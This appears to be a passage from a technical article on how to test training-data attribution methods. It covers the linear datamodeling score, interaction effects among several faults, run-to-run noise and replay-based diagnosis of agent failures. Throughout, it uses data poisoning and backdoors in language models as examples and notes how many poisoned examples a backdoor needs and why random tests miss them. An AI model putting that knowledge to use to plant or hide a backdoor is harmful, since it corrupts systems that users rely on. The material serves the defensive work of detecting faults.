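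Testing only single faults and pairs takes 56 datasets for ten faults. But this would miss the earlier case of three suppliers who each deliver enough poison, because every pairwise interaction would be zero. The company could instead follow Mueller's advice to test in both directions, removing each fault alone and then adding each one alone to the cleaned data. Together with the full and the fully cleaned datasets, this takes 22 datasets for ten faults, and it would detect all three suppliers. It would still miss a failure caused by either A and B together or C and D together, because removing any one fault wouldn't end the failure and adding any one wouldn't produce it.

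Developers of large models often test one data source at a time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training smaller models on data drawn half from an established mixture and half from the new source under test. This can reveal a conflict between the new source and the established data. It can miss a failure that two new sources cause only together, because each test includes only one of them.

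### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually test attribution methods with random removals instead of planned ones. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. To compute it, they draw random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and retrain the model several times on each subset. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of the examples it contains and compare this prediction with the average output of the retrained models:

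$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=\operatorname{corr}_{\text{rank}}\Big(\sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i(q),\ \bar f_q(S_m)\Big)_{m=1,\dots,M}.$$

$\tau_i(q)$ is example $i$'s score for query $q$, and $\bar f_q(S_m)$ is the average output after training on subset $S_m$. The correlation compares the two rankings of the $M$ subsets, and researchers then average it over many queries.

A method can have a high LDS and still miss a small group of faulty examples with a large combined effect. Suppose 10,000 ordinary examples each shift the output by 0.01, half of them up and half down, while 200 faulty examples each push it up by 0.02, and all these effects are additive. Across random halves of the data, the ordinary examples contribute a variance of 0.25 and the faulty ones only 0.02. A method that scored the ordinary examples correctly and gave every faulty example a score of zero would have an LDS of about 0.96. But removing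 all the faulty examples would lower the output by 4, nearly eight times the standard deviation across random halves.

Random halves also rarely contain the combinations that matter. In the earlier example of two suppliers with 80 poisoned examples each and a backdoor that needs 50, a random half keeps about 80 of the 160. The chance that it keeps fewer than 50 is below one in a million. The backdoor would work in almost every retrained model, so the test would provide no information about which supplier's removal matters.

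### When exact scores are not enough

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin et al., 2026) gives an example in which exact Shapley values don't predict whether a model succeeds. The model succeeds only if its training data include group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the predicted total for any two groups is 1/2. But four of the six possible pairs succeed and two fail. Because the prediction is the same for every pair, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) is undefined.

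They propose datamodels that predict the outcome for a whole subset from sums of products:

$$\hat v(z)=\sum_{r=1}^{R} f_{r1}(z_1)\,f_{r2}(z_2)\cdots f_{rd}(z_d),$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if group $j$ is in the training data and 0 otherwise. Each factor $f_{rj}$ has one value when the group is present and another when it is absent, and the method learns both values from retrained models. A product can represent an effect that involves many groups without a separate coefficient for every combination. A variant links the groups in a chain.

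The test of these models used small transformers trained on subsets of 24 data groups. The task was to apply several arithmetic steps in a row, and some groups taught the same step. Each method learned from 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible subsets. It then predicted the results for other subsets and the effect of removing every group that taught a given step. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

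| Method | Error on other subsets | Error on joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Pairs of groups | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Up to three groups, few terms | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Sum of products | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Chain of products | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The method with a few terms for up to three groups predicted other subsets much better than the linear method, but its error on joint removal was more than twice as large. A company that wants to know the effect of removing two faults together should therefore test that prediction directly. The redundant groups here were useful data rather than faults, but the same problem arises when several sources can each cause a failure.

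Another of their experiments did contain faults, in the form of flipped labels in three of ten data groups. The researchers trained a simple classifier, built on a frozen language model, once on each of the 1,024 combinations of groups. The linear datamodel's error in predicting the effects of single removals was 0.310, compared with 0.077 for the chain of products and 0.009 for a kernel method, which compares whole subsets. The nonlinear methods learned from about 70% of the combinations, and training a large network that many times would be impractical.

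Interactions can matter for random subsets too. In *GRASP* (2026), a study of attribution for pretraining data, adding interaction terms to a sum of single scores raised the average rank correlation with retraining results from 0.086 to 0.360. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows how to estimate the error the best linear datamodel would leave, without fitting it. A large error would be a reason not to rely on sums.

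### Differences between training runs

An interaction is especially sensitive to noise between training runs because it combines four measurements. If failure rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, a single run per dataset gives an interaction with a standard error of 10 points. The 30-point interaction in the worked case would probably be detectable with single runs, but distinguishing the 2-point effect of removing A's pictures from zero would take about 48 runs on each of the two datasets.

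Small interactions take many runs to measure. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), which studies payments to contributors in open research challenges, estimates that detecting an interaction worth 1% of the baseline score would take 132 runs per pair of changes. The paper predicted a clearly positive interaction in one experiment with ten runs per combination, but the prediction failed. It also shows that treating negative estimates as zero creates an upward bias. With a standard error of 10 points and no real interaction, the average estimate would be about 4 points.

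Averages can hide a difference between causes. A failure rate of 40% could mean that every trained model misreads 40% of the photographs, or that half the models misread 80% and the others none. In the second case, models learn the backdoor only in some training runs, and a company that retrained once might think it had repaired the data when it had just been lucky.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats training as drawing a model from a probability distribution. It measures how removing an example changes the average output, the variance, or the whole distribution. Changes to the whole distribution are measured with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression problem, removing the example with the largest effect on the distribution shifted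 the average only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. A different example had the largest effect on the average.

They say the LDS tests only effects on the average, and they propose versions that test other changes. They also argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", so enough runs should reveal the effect of a single example. For the two faults, the company could compare the spread of failure rates across all four datasets as well as the averages.

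Noise also lowers the LDS of a good method. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* describes the effect with the formula

$$\text{observed correlation}=\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where $R$ is the number of runs per subset and $\lambda$ is the variance between runs divided by the variance between subsets. For an image network on CIFAR-10, the median $\lambda$ was 3.43. Even a perfect method would therefore reach a correlation of only about 0.77 with five runs per subset. For two language models, $\lambda$ was 0.19 and 0.39, so noise mattered much less.

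The remedy is to estimate the variance between runs from at least two runs per subset and subtract its contribution. In all three settings, this matched the accuracy of the standard five-run LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings. A separate correction for the limited number of subsets made 32 subsets as informative as 96 on CIFAR-10. These savings apply to a correlation over many subsets, so they don't reduce the number of runs needed to compare the four datasets for one pair of faults.

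The effect of removing data also depends on when in training it is removed. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) removed 1% of the data at a time from different periods of a language model's training. The typical effect on the loss was 44 times smaller in the last period than in the first. A company that removes a fault only from the later part of training may see almost no change, even if the same fault did damage earlier.

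### What a direct check costs

Li and colleagues ran a leave-one-out test of LoRIF, an influence method that compresses stored gradients to handle very large models. They took 1,024 text sequences and chose 50 at random. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, once on all the sequences and once without each of the 50 chosen sequences. This took $50\times(1+50)=2{,}550$ training runs.

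Within each seed, all the runs started from the same parameters and used the same batches, except that the removed sequence was missing from its batch. This pairing keeps much of the randomness from looking like an effect of the removal. The rank correlation between LoRIF's scores and the measured effects was 0.397, averaged over 487 queries, compared with 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method.

The experiment removed only single sequences, so it doesn't test whether LoRIF can predict joint effects. Fifty sequences form 1,225 pairs, and testing them all with 50 seeds each would take another 61,250 runs. Testing one diagnosis that names two faults would take only 200 runs with the same number of seeds. The hard part is narrowing the suspected causes to two groups before retraining.

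### Causes outside the training data

A deployed system can also fail because of its prompt, the tools it calls or the grader that judges its answers. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that someone who only reads the record of a failed run can't tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. It recommends restoring the system to an earlier state, changing only the suspected cause and running it again.

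Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe such a procedure in *CARE*, a framework for improving a food-delivery company's customer-service model. After reviewers confirm a failure, the system looks for its cause in the model, the prompt and written procedures, the tools and surrounding software, the judge, or the infrastructure. Where feasible, it replays the conversation, varying the model, the prompt and procedures, and the tools independently. If it can't isolate a cause, it keeps a "multi-cause or unknown" label. Only failures it attributes to the model become training data, so that the model doesn't learn to work around a broken tool.

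Varying one part at a time would miss redundant causes. Suppose an agent wrongly refunds an order because the procedure is ambiguous and a tool reports the wrong delivery status, and either problem is enough to cause the error. Correcting only the procedure or only the tool's output would not prevent the refund, and a different model might make the same mistake. The case would be labeled "unknown", although correcting both the procedure and the tool's output would fix it. Testing two versions each of the procedure, the tool's output and the model takes eight combinations, and replaying a conversation takes far less compute than retraining a model.

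If the refund requires both problems, correcting either one prevents it. The company might then repair whichever part it tested first and leave the other in place. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agent failures, gives credit for a change that prevents the failure, even if it doesn't address the earliest cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns individual steps of an agent's work and uses Shapley values to divide credit among steps that interact, but its validation used only synthetic cases.

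CARE also has a rule that can leave a second cause unexamined. If the earliest defect in a conversation came from a tool, the system sends the case for tool repair even if the model made errors later. Jiang and colleagues reason that the model made those errors from an already corrupted state. Some of them might still occur with a working tool, so the company would need to replay the conversation after the repair to find them.

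Over five rounds of training, the share of test conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. Engineers also changed the surrounding software between versions, so this drop doesn't show how often CARE identified the right cause. The report gives no figure for attribution accuracy.

The replays described in CARE don't vary the judge. The system checks the judge through independent review instead. A faulty judge can hide a successful repair. If it marks correct refusals as failures, correcting the refund procedure will appear to have no effect until someone corrects the judge too.
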